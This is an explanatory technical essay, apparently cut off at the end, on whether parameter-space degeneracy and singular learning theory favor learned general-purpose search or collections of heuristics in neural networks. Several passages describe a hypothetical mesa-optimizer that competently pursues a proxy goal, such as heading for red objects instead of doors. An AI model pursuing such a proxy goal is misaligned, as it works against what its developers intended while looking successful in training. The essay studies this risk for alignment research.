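# Whether parameter-space degeneracy favors general-purpose search or collections of specialized heuristics

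## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a mathematical formula with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to correct the network's errors on a set of examples. Usually, many different parameter settings produce exactly the same behavior on those examples. Degeneracy is the extent to which the parameters can change without changing that behavior.

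Some ways of doing a task constrain a model's parameters less than others, so they occupy more of parameter space. If training tends to end up in larger regions of that space, it will favor these solutions. This would be an inductive bias, which is anything that makes training produce one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well.

Researchers who study what advanced AI systems might learn have drawn opposite conclusions from parameter-space degeneracy. One camp expects it to favor compact, reusable computation, especially a general search process that takes a goal as input and works out how to reach it. The other expects it to favor a large collection of shallow rules, each good for a narrow set of situations. They disagree about which kind of solution leaves more parameters free, and to some extent about what "search" means.

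### Parameters, loss and volume

The smallest useful example is a network with two parameters, *a* and *b*, that turns an input *x* into the output *a* × *b* × *x*. It is trained on a single example, in which the input is 1 and the right output is 6. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, and here it is zero whenever *a* × *b* = 6. Gradient descent, the training procedure, starts from random values of *a* and *b* and changes them a little at a time, always in the direction that lowers the loss.

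If we plot *a* on one axis and *b* on the other, each point is one complete setting of the network, and the whole plane is its parameter space. A network with a million parameters has a parameter space of a million dimensions, but the same arithmetic applies. The zero-loss settings form a curve that runs through (1, 6), (2, 3) and (6, 1). Moving along the curve doesn't change the loss, so the curve marks a free direction. Neither *a* nor *b* is free on its own, because doubling *a* makes the answer wrong unless *b* halves too.

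Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that when a network has more parameters (*n*) than training examples (*d*), its best settings usually form a surface of *n* − *d* dimensions. The toy network fits this formula (2 − 1 = 1). With a million parameters and 50,000 examples, the surface would have 950,000 dimensions. Large networks therefore normally have free directions, and the dispute is over which solutions have more slack than this count implies.

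A solution here means a way of doing the training task, together with all the neighboring parameter settings that implement it. Its basin volume is the volume of the region around it where the loss stays within a chosen tolerance of its minimum. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019), for example, counted everything with a loss below 0.1. In the literature, "basin" can also mean the whole region from which training leads to a given low-loss area. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) uses "basin" only in this second sense, and uses "neighborhoods" and "local volume" for the first.

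A completely free direction can extend forever, which would make the volume infinite. To avoid this, Scherlis and Belrose weight each setting by the chance that the random draw of starting values would produce it, so the volume becomes a probability. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a probability of about one in 10^360,000,000 that a random draw would behave almost exactly like the trained model. We can learn little from one such probability by itself, but we might learn a lot from the ratio between two.

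Training loss does not distinguish between solutions that fit the training data equally well. Huang and colleagues showed this with two classifiers for photographs of house numbers. Both had the same architecture, started from the same parameter values and reached 100% accuracy on the training images. The first, trained in the ordinary way, got 97.1% of new images right. For the second, they added a loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images, and it got 28.2% right. A perfect score on the training images therefore does not rule out solutions that do very badly on new images, although ordinary training does not find them.

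They explained this by the volume of the basins. The bad network sat in a narrower basin, and in a space of many dimensions a modest difference in width makes an enormous difference in volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) states that a minimum twice as flat along each of *N* parameters has 2^*N* times the volume. For a thousand parameters, that is a factor of about 10^301.

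Free parameters have an even stronger effect. Suppose that each parameter that matters must lie in a window 1/100 as wide as its range, while a free parameter can sit anywhere in its range. Solution A needs 60 parameters to be right, and solution B needs 50. Then A fills (1/100)^60 of the space, or 10^−120, and B fills (1/100)^50, or 10^−100. Ten more free parameters have given B 10^20 times the volume. The total number of parameters in the network drops out of the comparison. The tolerance does not: with windows of 1/10, the same ten parameters would be worth a factor of only 10^10. (The learning coefficient, which measures how fast basin volume shrinks as the tolerance goes to zero, removes this dependence on an arbitrary choice.)

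A blog post by the research group EleutherAI states the hypothesis that the odds of training ending in one region of parameter space instead of another roughly match the ratio of their volumes. This hypothesis is contested. EleutherAI did not find volume to be a good predictor in its own small experiments, and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes the recent experimental results as seemingly contradictory.

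Fan and colleagues also point out that volume can add up across many separate solutions. A type of solution with small basins can still occupy more total volume if it has enough of them. In the example above, that would take 10^20 solutions the size of A for every one the size of B.

### Two ways to solve a maze

Imagine two networks trained to solve the same mazes. Each receives a picture of a maze with a start and an exit, and has to output the moves from one to the other. Both get every training maze right.

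The first network runs a path search. It marks the squares one step from the start, then the squares one step from those, and so on until it reaches the goal square, and then it traces the route backwards. This procedure doesn't depend on the particular maze, so it works from any start to any goal. A small group of values inside the network holds the position of the goal square, and the search heads for whatever position is stored there. This group of values is a goal slot, meaning a localized part of a network whose content sets the target of the network's search. Someone who overwrote it could send the route to any reachable square in the maze.

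The second network stores a great many local rules, such as "turn left at the blue wall" or "go straight on where two corridors cross". Each of these is a heuristic, a rule specialized to a narrow set of situations that maps what is observed fairly directly to an output. If the exit in the training mazes always lay to the left of the blue wall, the rule works, even though no part of the network represents the exit at all. (Computer scientists also use "heuristic" for rules of thumb that guide a search, like trying first the squares that are closest to the goal in a straight line. Those speed a search up. The rules in the second network do without one.)

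The search machinery needs a set of parameters once, and can then handle each new maze without more. A single rule may need very few parameters, but the network needs many rules. It is not obvious which approach uses fewer parameters in total, and the two camps calculate the totals differently.

Nobody could tell the two networks apart by their behavior on the training mazes. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), the paper that started this discussion, defines an optimizer by its internal structure, as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching.

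They called a trained network that runs such a search a mesa-optimizer, and contrasted it with "a network of highly-tuned heuristics". They argued that selection for compact policies favors learned optimizers, because a general path-finding procedure has a shorter description than the list of turns through a long enough maze. They did not test this argument experimentally, and in 2019 they expected it to apply mainly to systems more advanced than those that existed then.

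### What counts as search

In some of the later argument, people meant different things by "search". Ivan Vendrov described it as "enumerating possible actions and evaluating their consequences", by which he means a process that compares many candidates and returns the best. He doubts that gradient descent selects for search, largely because this process takes a lot of computation.

John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, replied that people do not plan by listing complete plans and scoring each one, and that good algorithms mostly do not either. Someone who needs groceries notices that free time is scarce and shops are plentiful, so they first look for a gap in the calendar and then pick a shop near where they will be. A standard route-finding program looking for a way from Los Angeles to Seattle solves smaller problems, such as the way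 to Sacramento, and builds on those.

Wentworth therefore defines general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs, as a process that takes any goal from a broad class and returns a plan that scores well on it. The process might break the problem into parts and run itself again on each one, or it might ignore most of the constraints at first and add them back later. An observer evaluates consequences to check whether the process has worked, but the process itself need not include that step.

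The maze-solver that spreads out from the start counts as search under both definitions. They can disagree about the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, which eliminates the unknowns one by one. Vendrov would not call this method search, because it never considers a wrong answer. It works on a whole class of problems, so it counts as search under Wentworth's definition if that class is broad enough.

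One can therefore consistently deny that networks learn search in Vendrov's sense and expect them to learn it in Wentworth's. Wentworth's sense is the relevant one for the question about parameter space. In his version of the compactness argument, a policy that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, and the saving would come from reusing one procedure for many goals, however few candidates that procedure considers. Vendrov's worry about computation still applies under the broader definition, but it becomes a question about particular algorithms.

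General-purpose search and heuristics are two ends of a continuum, and one system can mix them. A commenter on Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) offered the chess engine Stockfish as an example. It speeds up its search through moves with highly specialized rules for judging whether a position is winning. If its goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but the rules and the tables of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth expects the rules inside a learned search to carry over to new goals better than Stockfish's do, because many of them depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. For example, straight-line distance is a decent guide for planning a road trip to any destination.

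*Searching for Goals* adds a learned example of a mixture. It studies a small agent trained by reward in a toy open-ended world and reports an attempt to redirect the agent toward other goals by intervening on its internals. The agent appeared to have goal-dependent reflexes that an intervention could at least partly redirect, but it did not appear to have any long-range planning.

### How each kind would fail

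The two networks behave differently outside the training mazes. If the blue wall is painted green, the second network's rule no longer triggers. The network takes a wrong turn or stops, and its errors have no particular direction. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) predicts something like this for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It holds that a model can do a task if its training included similar enough tasks, and otherwise fails. On this theory, switching from chess to a variant with slightly different rules should hurt a language model's performance more than a person's. This is a claim about performance, and several kinds of internal mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

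The first network would cope with the green wall. Its characteristic failure is to pursue the wrong thing competently. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red, with a reward for reaching a door. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn exactly the same reward in training, so either one could end up in the goal slot. The second is a proxy goal, a goal that agrees with the intended one in training but is not the same goal. Now put the agent in mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. It may make its way to the red objects every time, with all its navigational skill intact. (It may also just fail, as they note.)

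Pursuing a proxy is the more worrying failure in a powerful system, because the system applies its search ability to the wrong goal. It is also the failure with a more obvious place to intervene. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes using tools that read a network's internals to find its search process and its own concept of what people want, then directing the search toward that concept. This would not work in a network made only of rules like "turn left at the blue wall", because it would have no search process to redirect. Wentworth does not consider the proposal robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

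## Counting free parameters and the learning coefficient

The earlier comparison between a solution that needs 60 parameters and one that needs 50 assumed that every parameter was either completely free or had to lie in a narrow window. If real networks were like that, we could find out whether search or heuristics leaves more room in parameter space by counting free parameters. The count is right for some solutions but not all, and it can be wrong even for losses simple enough to work out by hand.

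### The simple count

Take a network with N parameters, and suppose that N_free of them can vary without any effect on the loss. Suppose also that each of the remaining k = N − N_free parameters adds its own squared term. Near the solution the loss is then w₁² + w₂² + … + w_k², where each w is a parameter's distance from its best value. (The minimum loss counts as zero here, because only the excess above it matters.)

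Let V(ε) be the basin volume at tolerance ε. The loss stays below ε as long as the k constrained parameters lie inside a k-dimensional ball of radius √ε. The ball's volume grows as the k-th power of its radius, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(k/2). The free parameters multiply this by the width of their range, which doesn't depend on ε.

The learning coefficient λ is the exponent of ε in this law as ε goes to zero. In this case, therefore,

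λ = (N − N_free)/2.

The formula fits the toy network that outputs *a* × *b* × *x*, where one of the two directions is free, so λ = (2 − 1)/2 = 1/2. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives this formula as the reason for treating λ as a count of the parameters that matter.

We can also interpret λ in bits. If we halve the error tolerance, the volume of acceptable settings shrinks by a factor of 2^λ, so we need about λ more bits to specify where they are in parameter space. A solution with 50 constrained parameters has λ = 25, so each halving requires about 25 more bits. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) uses this interpretation to present λ as a measure of a solution's complexity.

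The learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which different parameters can give the same function. Watanabe showed that the volume in general follows

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for small ε, where c is a constant, log is the natural logarithm and m is a positive whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out and only the power of ε remains. Watanabe's original coefficient describes the whole parameter space. Lau and colleagues introduced a local version, which restricts the volume to the neighborhood of one solution. A comparison between a search solution and a heuristic solution in the same network needs the local version.

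### Where the count fails

The table gives three losses, with each parameter running from −1 to 1.

| Loss | V(ε) | λ | m | Hessian rank at the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁², in a network with three parameters | 8√ε | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂², with two parameters | 4√ε × (1 + ½ log 1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 0 |
| w⁴, with one parameter | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |

The count handles the first loss correctly. Two of the three parameters are free, and (3 − 2)/2 = 1/2.

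We get the second loss by changing the right answer in the toy network from 6 to 0. The loss becomes (*a* × *b*)², which is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the perfect settings form a cross. From the center of the cross, we can move along either arm without raising the loss, but not along both at once, because *b* must stay at zero once *a* is nonzero. If both directions were free at once, λ would be zero. Instead, apart from a logarithmic factor, the region where the loss stays below ε shrinks as √ε, as it would with one ordinary constrained parameter. The logarithm comes from the area around the crossing, which can add substantially to the total. At ε = 10^−6, the region's area is about 0.032, eight times the area of a plain strip around one arm.

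The third loss has one parameter, which is constrained only very loosely near its best value because a fourth power grows more slowly than a square near zero. The parameter has to lie within ε^(1/4) of zero, so λ = 1/4 and it counts as half a parameter.

Researchers usually look for constrained directions with the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. At a minimum of the loss, the Hessian's rank is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves upward like a parabola. When every direction is either parabolic or completely flat, half the rank equals λ. For w₁²w₂² and w⁴, all the second derivatives are zero at the origin, so half the rank is zero, which is lower than λ in both cases.

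If the loss has r parabolic directions at its minimum, then r/2 is a lower bound on the learning coefficient λ. A suitable change of coordinates separates the parabolic directions from the rest, and the learning coefficients of the two groups add up. The parabolic group contributes r/2. The other group contributes zero if the loss is completely flat there, and something positive otherwise. λ also has an upper bound, because a loss with no parabolic part rises no faster than a fourth power near its minimum, so each remaining direction contributes at most 1/4.

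These bounds can be far apart. A network with a million parameters and a Hessian of rank 10,000 has a λ somewhere between 5,000 and 252,500. Comparing two solutions by Hessian rank alone assumes that the remaining directions add nothing to λ.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, prove a condition under which the simple count is correct. They count the independent ways the network's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. If that number is the same at all points near the solution, λ is exactly half of it. The condition fails in both problem cases. In the toy network with target 0, small changes have no effect on the output at the center of the cross but do have an effect everywhere else. So the count can go wrong only at points where more parameter changes leave the output unaffected than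 at neighboring points. These points matter most in singular learning theory because extra volume can come from them.

### What a lower coefficient is worth

Bayesian statistics connects the shape that λ describes to learning. A Bayesian learner starts by giving every parameter setting some weight. For each training example, it multiplies that weight by the probability that the setting assigned to the right answer. If a setting's average loss per example, measured as a negative log-probability, is L, then over n examples the learner multiplies its weight by e^(−nL).

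Now add up the weight in the neighborhood of one solution. Settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum keep nearly the full factor, and the factor falls off quickly beyond that. The total is therefore roughly e^(−nL) × V(1/n), which is e^(−nL) × n^(−λ) up to a constant. Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy of the solution,

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The learner puts more weight on solutions with lower free energy. The first term penalizes poor fit, and the second penalizes constrained parameters. (If the multiplicity is above 1, there is also a much smaller correction of −(m − 1) log log n.)

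When two solutions have equal loss, the first terms cancel and the odds in favor of the more degenerate one are n^Δλ, where Δλ is the difference in their learning coefficients. One extra constrained parameter raises λ by 1/2, so with a million training examples it lowers a solution's odds by a factor of √1,000,000 = 1,000, or about 10 bits. If one solution constrains a hundred fewer parameters than the other, Δλ = 50 and the odds in its favor are 10^300 to 1.

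A tiny difference in loss can cancel this advantage. The lower learning coefficient reduces the free energy by 50 × log(1,000,000), or about 691 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Over a million examples, that is about 0.0007 nats per example. If the less degenerate solution's average training loss is lower by more than that, it has the lower free energy.

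The balance shifts toward accuracy as data accumulates, because n grows much faster than log n. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) work out that a simpler but less accurate solution should beat a more complex and accurate one as long as n/log n is smaller than Δλ divided by the loss gap. With Δλ = 50 and a loss gap of 0.0007, the odds favor the simpler solution by about 10^220 to 1 after 100,000 examples, but favor the more complex one by about 10^2,690 to 1 after ten million.

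The learning coefficient is therefore mainly a tie-breaker between search and heuristics. It could decide between two networks that solve the same training mazes perfectly. With enough data, however, a lower coefficient could not make up for noticeably worse performance on the training task, whether the worse network uses a compact search process or a collection of heuristics.

In this argument, "simpler" means having a smaller learning coefficient, regardless of how many parameters the network has (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). A smaller learning coefficient is not the same as a shorter program either, although the case for search relies on a connection between the two. *Math for AI safety* also notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning and doesn't directly apply to gradient descent. The odds above are therefore predictions about an idealized learner.

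### Tolerance and the effective parameter count

The definition of λ takes the tolerance all the way to zero. Real training uses a finite amount of data and stops at some point, so the region that matters has a finite size. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the problem with the loss

L = c²w² + w⁴,

where c is small. This is a parameter with a weak parabolic constraint and a quartic one on top.

The two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴. When ε is much larger than c⁴, the quartic term dominates, the volume is about 2ε^(1/4), and the parameter behaves as if λ were 1/4. When ε is much smaller than c⁴, the parabolic term dominates. The condition is then c²w² < ε, so w must lie within √ε/c of zero, the volume is about 2√ε/c, and the exponent is 1/2. (The paper prints different powers of c for the crossover and the second volume, but the ones here follow from the loss.) With c = 0.1,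 the change happens around ε = 0.0001. The strict definition always gives λ = 1/2 for this parameter, even if no training run reaches losses small enough for the parabolic term to dominate.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore define the learning coefficient at tolerance ε, λ(ε), as the slope of log V(ε) against log ε at that tolerance. In the example, λ(ε) rises smoothly from 1/4 to 1/2 as ε shrinks, passing through 1/3 at ε = 2c⁴.

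The tolerance ε also affects how we count heuristics. Suppose one rule decides the outcome in one maze out of 100,000, and getting that maze wrong gives a loss of 1. Without the rule, the average loss rises by 0.00001. The rule's parameters therefore count as free at a tolerance of 0.0001 but as constrained at 0.000001. The core of a search process that handles every maze is constrained at both tolerances. The choice of ε can therefore change how the two kinds of solution compare, even if we agree on how each one works.

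Bushnaq and colleagues had two further complaints about λ as a description of what a trained network does. The first is that networks with the same loss can behave differently. If a network solves 95% of its training mazes, another setting of its parameters might solve a different 95%. The loss is the same, so the standard definition can treat a move between the two as a free direction, although it changes what the network does. The second complaint is that λ makes sense only at a minimum of the loss, and people often want to study networks that haven't reached one.

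Their solution to both is the behavioral loss. It takes the trained network as the standard and measures how far the outputs of an altered copy depart from it:

L_B(θ) = average over the training inputs x of ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖²,

where θ* stands for the trained parameters, θ for the altered ones, and f for the network's output. The trained network always has a behavioral loss of zero, so it always sits at a minimum. A direction is free only if moving along it leaves the output unchanged on every training input. Since this is a stricter requirement than an unchanged average loss, Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the behavioral learning coefficient is at least as high as the ordinary one. For language models, they suggest comparing the predicted probabilities of the next word instead of the squared distance between outputs.

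The effective parameter count is twice the learning coefficient of the behavioral loss at the chosen tolerance:

N_eff(ε) = 2λ_B(ε).

N_eff(ε) equals N − N_free in the simple case and can be fractional otherwise. For example, a parameter with loss w⁴ counts as 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that N_eff(ε) is the number of parameters needed to describe the network's behavior, up to noise of size ε, after removing all redundancy, such as unused dimensions in a layer. How to choose ε is an open problem. They suggest basing the choice on the question being studied, for instance by using the variation between networks trained on the same task from different random starts.

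The behavioral loss compares outputs only on training inputs, so it would be zero between the two maze networks. Their effective parameter counts remain distinct because each count is restricted to the neighborhood of its own solution.

The effective parameter count leaves out the constant in front of the power of ε. Compare a parameter with loss w² to one with loss 0.01w² + w⁴, which is the example above with c = 0.1. At ε = 10^−6 both have an exponent of about 1/2, so both count as one parameter. But the first can range over a width of 0.002 and the second over about 0.02, ten times as much. Three parameters like the second would together increase the volume by a factor of 1,000, the same as making one parameter completely free when there are a million examples. In the limit of infinite data, the exponent determines which solution has the larger basin. With finite data, a solution with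 more effective parameters could still have the larger basin if enough of them are loosely constrained.

### Estimating the coefficient in trained networks

λ is hard to compute exactly. The general method requires a difficult technique from algebraic geometry, and mathematicians have applied it successfully to only a few kinds of model. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that works for every polynomial loss with two variables. The loss of a practical network has millions or billions of variables, so researchers estimate λ by sampling.

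The usual estimator, which Lau and colleagues introduced, starts at the trained parameters and wanders around nearby. It takes small gradient steps, adds random noise to each one, and uses a spring-like pull to stay close to the starting point. (The name of this procedure is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD.) The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss along the way − loss at the start).

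Here β is an inverse temperature. The larger nβ is, the more the samples concentrate at low loss. Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n, which makes nβ about 72,000 for a million examples.

This works because each kind of direction raises the average loss by a predictable amount. A parabolic direction adds 1/(2nβ), which becomes 1/2 when multiplied by nβ. A quartic direction contributes 1/4, and a free direction contributes nothing. Sampling therefore gives the sum of these contributions without anyone having to identify the directions.

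Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices and are among the few large models with known learning coefficients. The estimates tracked the theoretical values closely in networks of up to 100 million parameters. For ResNet18, an image classifier, they had no true values to compare with and recommended looking only at differences in the estimates between networks in similar conditions.

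The check was limited, however, because Lau and colleagues compared estimates at randomly generated parameters with the lowest λ the network can have, which is only a lower bound on the true value at those parameters. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) constructed parameter settings whose λ they could calculate exactly, some at the most degenerate points of a network and some at more typical ones. They used these settings to test five samplers. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical points but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. At the step sizes where its average error was close to zero, a significant fraction of its runs diverged. Two samplers that adapt their step size to each parameter did better overall and ranked networks in the right order more often, but their estimates were too high at typical points.

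Either pattern of error would exaggerate the gap between a more degenerate solution and a less degenerate one. The estimates are more reliable for ranking solutions than for measuring the gap between them, which is a problem when comparing search with heuristics because the dispute is about the size of such a gap.

Results also depend on settings that researchers pick by hand. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) used step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 across five experiments to keep the sampler stable. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing the temperature. The bias of the estimate shrinks only as 1/log(nβ), while a larger nβ makes the sampler move less and its results noisier. If nβ is too small, the sampler may leave the basin. *Dynamics of Transient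 Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) chose nβ = 30 from a grid of values. By the 1/log rule, raising nβ from 30 to 72,000 would cut the bias by a factor of only about three.

When Hitchcock and Hoogland set the step size too high on a small language model, one of the adaptive samplers visibly crashed, but plain SGLD could return plausible numbers that were wrong. No theorem rules this out, because the existing proofs that such samplers converge rely on assumptions that Hitchcock and Hoogland show to be false even for deep linear networks.

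The estimator also subtracts the loss at the starting point, which makes sense only if that point is close to a minimum. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, measured how much this matters in small networks that classify handwritten digits. After one pass through the training data, the same samples gave an average estimate of −3,161, 235 or 4,323, depending on which loss Cai subtracted. A true λ can't be negative. After a hundred passes, the values were 373 and 91, which were closer together but still differed by a factor of four. Cai tested only one kind of network in this part of the work.

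Noise causes a similar problem. For the loss u², where λ is known to be 1/2, Cai got about 11 by using the lowest noisy measurement as the minimum. For u²v², the cross-shaped example, the correct answer at a realistic temperature is about 0.43 rather than 1/2, because the logarithm from the multiplicity fades slowly.

The sampler may also miss rare patterns in the data. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) proves that if simplifying the data barely changes the gradients in some region, sampling runs on the original and simplified data will stay close together there. The estimate then reveals little about what the simplification removed. It could therefore miss parameters that matter only in rare situations, like the rule for one maze in 100,000.

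In larger language models, the sampler may not stay in the neighborhood at all. Ji and colleagues studied individual components of Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a bracket-matching task. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they pulled the sampler back strongly enough to preserve the predictions, the result depended almost entirely on the pull. They concluded that researchers have to set the boundaries of the neighborhood explicitly.

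They did this with a behavioral loss based on the model's own predicted probabilities and found that the loss inside the region was almost purely parabolic, so they could count the constrained directions at any temperature from the curvatures alone. The count never settled on a value, and it grew about sixteenfold when inverse temperature increased a hundredfold between the two highest settings they describe. The curvatures ranged from large to small without a gap, so there was no natural cutoff between parameters that matter and parameters that don't.

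This is one model on one artificial task. If it is typical, a large language model's effective parameter count depends on the tolerance, and anyone who claims that search uses fewer parameters than heuristics would have to specify the tolerance. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume itself instead of the exponent. Their method needs only a small number of samples, works away from a minimum, and includes the constant that λ leaves out, but it still requires a choice of tolerance.

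## The case that general-purpose search leaves more parameters free

The argument for search predates the tools for estimating learning coefficients in large networks, and it relies on the simple count, which treats each parameter as either needed or free. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues argued for search from description length. In 2022, Wentworth restated the argument in terms of free parameters, reasoning that a policy that leaves more parameters free fills more of parameter space, so training is more likely to find it.

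### Why compactness would favor search

A network that has to do well on many different tasks can use either separate machinery for each one or a few general pieces that work for all of them. If both approaches perform equally well and training favors compactness, the network will end up with the general pieces.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a learned search process as a compressed version of the policy it produces, because the parameters encode how to find a good policy instead of the policy itself. The search can also identify important features of its environment as it runs, so the parameters don't have to store them in advance. The amount of compression depends on the task. Chess and Go have an enormous number of positions, but a single strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, plays well in all of them. Tic-tac-toe is so small that simple rules solve it, and training data that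 are random noise can't be compressed.

They also identified a pressure toward compactness that exists in evolution but not in deep learning. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, so the brain's design has to fit into a much smaller description. Deep learning sets every weight directly, so it has no such bottleneck. If Wentworth's argument about free parameters is right, deep learning would be under pressure toward compactness even without one.

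Wentworth gives two further reasons to expect a search process whose goal can be swapped. One is that search calls itself on subproblems. For the route-finding program, getting to Sacramento is the same kind of problem as getting to Seattle, with a different end point. If Seattle were built into the search process, the network would need another process for Sacramento. If the destination is an input, one process can handle both. So even a system with a single final goal could save parameters by having a retargetable search process, meaning one that accepts different goals. (In a network that runs each layer only once, every call might need its own copy of the machinery, which would cancel the saving.)

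The other reason concerns heuristics, without which search is usually too slow. If every goal needed its own set, most of the saving would disappear, but Wentworth argues that most heuristics depend on the environment and can serve many goals. A search process can even generate them by dropping some of a problem's constraints and solving the easier problem first. In a maze without walls, the shortest route is a straight line, so the straight-line distance to the exit, wherever the exit is, is a reasonable guide to which squares to try first.

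He attributes the pattern to the same few constraints, such as time and money, limiting people who pursue very different goals. If he is right, the heuristics belong to the shared core, and a network needs parameters for them only once. But this is an empirical claim about environments, and it has exceptions, such as Stockfish's rules for judging chess positions.

### A break-even count

As a hypothetical example, suppose a search process uses 50,000 parameters plus 50 for each goal, while a specialized rule uses 1,000 parameters for each task. For *T* tasks, search uses 50,000 + 50*T* parameters and the rules use 1,000*T*. The rules use fewer parameters for up to 52 tasks, and search uses fewer from 53 tasks on. At 200 tasks, search needs 60,000 parameters and the rules need 200,000.

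If all of these parameters are fully constrained, the search solution's learning coefficient is lower by 140,000/2 = 70,000. If both solutions fit a million training examples equally well, a Bayesian learner would favor search by 10^420,000 to 1.

This conclusion depends heavily on how many parameters a rule takes. The break-even point is the size of the search core divided by the difference in size between a rule and a goal, which here is 50,000/950, or about 53 tasks. If a rule takes only 100 parameters, search uses fewer parameters only after 1,000 tasks. If a rule takes 50 or fewer, search never uses fewer. Overlap between rules has the same effect as smaller rules, since a 1,000-parameter rule that serves 20 tasks takes 50 parameters per task.

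The count also assumes that 50 parameters are enough to specify a goal and that one search core can handle every task. So the argument works only if the tasks differ enough that rules can't share much, but have enough in common for a single search process to solve them all.

### From short programs to large volumes

The argument needs a step from description length to volume, which is easy for computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on a given universal computer. If a program has *N* bits and the function needs only *K* of them, the other *N* − *K* can be anything, as long as the computer never acts on them. About 2^(*N*−*K*) of the 2^*N* possible programs therefore compute the function, so a program picked at random does so with probability of about 2^−*K*.

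*Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* gives the example of a 1,000-bit program, which has nearly 2^1000 versions that are 2,000 bits long, each with different code that never runs. The program therefore has an advantage of a factor of nearly 2^1000 over one that needs all 2,000 bits, even if nobody has set out to prefer short programs.

The unused bits in this padding argument correspond to free parameters. The argument gives only a minimum for a function's share, because programs other than padded copies of the shortest one may also compute the function. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* points out that something can be simple by having many codes as well as by having a short one.

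The argument is harder to apply to neural networks. A program can contain an end marker, and whatever comes after it has no effect. Networks have no such marker, and every weight takes part in the calculation, so something has to keep the weights a solution doesn't need from interfering.

Lucius Bushnaq, who helped develop the behavioral loss, ran into this problem when he tried to connect deep learning to Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian learning over all possible programs that gives shorter programs more initial weight. Nobody can compute it exactly, but Sterkenburg (2026) notes that researchers regularly cite it as a possible part of the explanation for modern deep learning.

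In *Proof idea SLT to AIT* (2025), Bushnaq sketched a proof that short programs take up more volume in a transformer's parameter space than long ones, even if every weight setting starts out equally likely. The transformer would simulate a universal computer and store the program in its weights, and each bit the program didn't need would leave some weights free. Bushnaq stopped unused units from activating by giving them a large negative bias. A unit's other weights can then vary freely, as long as they don't become large enough to overcome the bias.

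The construction used a number of parameters proportional to the network's width for each bit of program code, so a network a thousand units wide needed thousands of parameters per bit. Bushnaq thought a better design might reduce this to one. The finished version, *From SLT to AIT* (2025), still had an extra factor, which he attributed to the difficulty of making unused parameters harmless whatever their values. He thinks some neural network architectures probably don't favor short programs the way a universal computer does. He left open whether transformers that write out intermediate steps do.

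If the overhead of simulating a computer multiplied the number of parameters that search and heuristics need by the same factor, it would not change which one needs fewer. But the overhead may not be equal, because a network's architecture could implement a rule that maps an observation fairly directly to an output without simulating a computer. Only search would then carry the overhead, and its shorter description might not give it a larger volume of parameter space.

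Ivan Vendrov raised a different objection to the volume argument. He argued that if so many parameters were free, a network with 10 to 100 times fewer parameters could be trained to copy a model like GPT-3, a process called distillation. In 2022 he put the practical limit at about a factor of two. One reply was that a solution with half of its directions free would already be extremely degenerate. Another was that free directions need not line up with individual parameters. When the toy network *a* × *b* × *x* computes 6*x*, one of its two directions is free, but setting either parameter to zero gives the wrong answer. This explains why we can't always delete a weight for every free direction, but it's a weaker reply to the point about copying, because a new network with a single parameter could also compute 6*x*.

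### Why the learning coefficient is not program length

Mathematicians have made the link between program length and the learning coefficient λ precise in one setting, which uses Turing machines instead of neural networks. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine by reading that machine's table from a separate tape.

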